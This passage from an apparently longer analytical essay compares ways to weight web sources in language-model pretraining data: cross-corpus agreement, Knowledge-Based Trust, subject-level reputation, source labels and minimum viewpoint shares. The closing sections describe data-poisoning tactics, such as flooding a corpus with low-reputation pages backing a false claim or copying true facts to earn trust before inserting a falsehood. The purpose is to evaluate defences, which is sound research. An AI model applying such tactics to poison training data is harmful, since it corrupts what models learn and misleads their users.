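Alrashed and Orabona instead treat copies as a sign of quality. They combined seven Arabic web corpora and kept only documents that appeared in at least two of them, which left 54.1 billion of 177.8 billion deduplicated tokens. A model trained on this text scored 0.161 on their benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for one trained on the best single corpus, ArabicWeb24.

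Requiring corpora to agree on a page removes a larger share of unusual pages than of ordinary ones. Suppose each of seven corpora independently keeps an ordinary page with 50% probability and an unusual one with 20%. Requiring a page to appear in at least two corpora instead of at least one reduces the share of ordinary pages kept from 99% to 94%, and the share of unusual pages from 79% to 42%. Alrashed and Orabona acknowledge that text found in only one corpus can be good, because ArabicWeb24 did well even though it had little in common with the others.

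### Judging claims instead of publishers

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, rated websites at Google by whether the facts on them were correct. Nobody could check billions of facts by hand, so their algorithm estimates the accuracy of the sources and the truth of the facts together:

1. Software extracts simple facts from each page, such as Barack Obama's nationality.
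2. Every source starts with the same assumed accuracy, such as 80%.
3. A source with accuracy *A* adds ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)) to the score of the answer it gives, where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. The algorithm converts the total scores into probabilities.
4. Each source's accuracy becomes the average probability of the facts it states.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

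In the paper's example, four pages say that Obama is American and two say that he is Kenyan. If each page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page adds 2.7 to the score of the answer it gives. "USA" gets a probability of 99.5% and "Kenya" 0.4%.

The calculation would be the same if the four pages were wrong and the two were right, so it can reinforce an error. Suppose each page also states nine undisputed facts. After one round, the four wrong pages have an estimated accuracy of 99.95% and the two correct ones 90%. The error's lead grows from 10.8 against 5.4 to 39.9 against 9.0. ANML's fallback rule has the same weakness, because it follows the majority when the majority and the credentials favor different answers.

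Dong and colleagues rely on the web's redundancy to prevent this. If most pages are right about most things, pages with many errors will stand out. Two sources with a record of 96% accuracy would even outweigh four with a record of 60%. But to outweigh nine sources with a record of 60%, a single source would have to make fewer than one error in 3.8 billion facts, because the algorithm assumes that the nine reached their answers independently. Counting copies as one source would make the method much fairer to dissenters, but Dong and colleagues describe detecting copying among billions of sources as an open problem.

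Even so, a careful but little-known site would do better under this system than under weights based on links. Dong and colleagues checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

The algorithm's calibration error fell from 0.042 to 0.004 when its starting accuracies came from Freebase, a collaboratively edited database. Freebase also supplied more than half of the test's answers, which may have inflated the improvement. On a contested question, a trusted database could repeat a mistake made by the publishers it relies on. A more basic limit is that the method handles facts such as birthplaces, which fit a standard form and usually have one answer, whereas the cause of a disease may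 need a paragraph of qualifications.

### Reputation by subject

A publisher's reliability can vary by subject, as PubMed's uneven results on scientific and political claims showed. Kondrup and colleagues predict a single score for each website, which hides such differences. Dong and colleagues' system can score a site separately for each type of fact, such as birth dates or nationalities.

Many web sources supply too little data to estimate their accuracy well. In the collection studied, 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five facts. The software merges such small sources with related ones, combining everything from the same site if necessary. When it started from default accuracy values, merging reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.090.

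Subject scores might have helped in the dispute over airborne COVID-19, because aerosol scientists had a strong record on how particles move through air. But someone would have had to classify the question as aerosol physics. If they had classified it as infectious disease, the scores would have favoured the official bodies that were wrong. Subject scores would not have reduced Duesberg's weight on HIV, because he was a distinguished virologist.

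### Labels in place of removal

Developers could also keep every document and put a source label in front of each one, as in metadata conditioning. In the 900/100 example, 920 documents come from reputable publishers, and 20 of those support B, as do all 80 documents from other sources. An ideal model trained with labels would assign B a probability of 2.2% when the prompt indicates a reputable source and 100% when it indicates an obscure one. The developer could prompt the model for the reputable answer by default, and users who wanted the dissenters' case could still get it.

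Labeling would leave junk in the corpus, however, where it would use up some of the model's capacity. Labels could also encourage a model to judge arguments by who makes them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that leading models give an argument less credit when it comes from a partisan source expected to oppose it. This is often the wrong response, because people who argue against their own side may have been persuaded by strong evidence. The experiments put the source's name in a prompt, so they don't show whether labels in pretraining have the same effect.

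### Minimum shares and false balance

A minimum share guarantees each documented position some fraction *f* of the text on a dispute. If the position's current share is *s*, the developer has to multiply the weight of its documents by

$$k = \frac{f\,(1-s)}{s\,(1-f)}$$

Raising claim B's share from 3.6% to 5% requires multiplying the weight of its pages by only 1.4. This could matter most for viewpoint coverage, because a model may learn nothing about a position that is too rare. But a position with one page in 1,000 would need a factor of 53 to reach 5%, and the model would train on the same page repeatedly.

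This can create false balance in a corpus. If the minority is right in one such dispute in 1,000, a 5% share makes the model's probability 50 times too high. Raising the size of each position to a power, as developers do for languages, has a similar effect. A power of 0.5 would give claim B a 25% share and the position with one page in 1,000 about 3%.

*UniMax* divides the training text among languages as evenly as possible, but limits how often any language's text can repeat. A similar limit could be a safeguard when weighting positions. With a limit of seven repeats, which *Olmo 3*'s developers use for their best web pages, the position with one page in 1,000 would get only 0.7%.

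Another option is to add text that describes a minority position and how much support it has, for example by saying that a few researchers defend position B and most reject it. The model could then learn to explain B without seeing many more documents that assert it. Nobody appears to have tested this for scientific disputes.

Some subjects may not need a minimum share of dissenting evidence. *AI Trustwashing Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, recommends that chatbots show users alternative views, except on consensus subjects such as vaccine safety, where it recommends authoritative guidance. This exception would prevent false balance on vaccines today, but in spring 2020 it could also have covered the WHO's mistaken statement that COVID-19 was not airborne.

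A developer could instead require that a position have support in a peer-reviewed journal. All four dissents described earlier would have qualified, including the two that were wrong. The minimum would therefore need an end date or a review, so that Wakefield's claim would lose its protection once large studies contradicted it.

### Flooding and the case for strict weights

All these methods are easier to justify when people who publish low-quality text aren't trying to influence the model. Governments already place large amounts of scripted news online, and anyone can now cheaply generate thousands of differently worded pages. Reputable publishers make the problem worse when they block crawlers.

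Suppose someone adds 9,000 pages on new, low-reputation sites to the 1,000 documents in the earlier example, all supporting a false claim C. The table shows how B, here the correct minority claim, and C would fare:

| Method | B before the flood | B after the flood | C after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 10% | 1.0% | 90% |
| Weights of 3 and 0.5 | 3.6% | 1.4% | 62% |
| The same weights with a power of 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.1% | 79% |
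| Low-reputation text removed | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Copies collapsed, if the flood repeats ten texts | 10% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Copies collapsed, if every page is new | 10% | 1.0% | 90% |

For B, removing low-reputation text is the worst option before the flood but better than any of the softer weights afterwards, because the flood crowds out the minority as well as the majority. Only collapsing copies works better, and only against a careless attacker who reuses the same texts.

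An attacker could exploit the other methods. Under Knowledge-Based Trust, a new site could earn a high accuracy score by copying thousands of true facts before adding a false one. Dong and colleagues already had trouble with trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi, and suggest giving them less weight. If every position were guaranteed at least 5% of the text on a dispute, an attacker could claim half of it by inventing ten positions, unless someone first decided which positions were genuine, and that decision would probably depend on reputation again.

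Strict removal fails if reputable sites reprint the false text. Even when it works, it discards the 80 documents from obscure publishers that support B, and any evidence that appears only in them. A developer might limit this loss by removing only pages from new sites with no record and giving softened weights to the rest. In the example, C would get nothing and B would keep its 5.5%, provided that none of the documents supporting B came from such sites.
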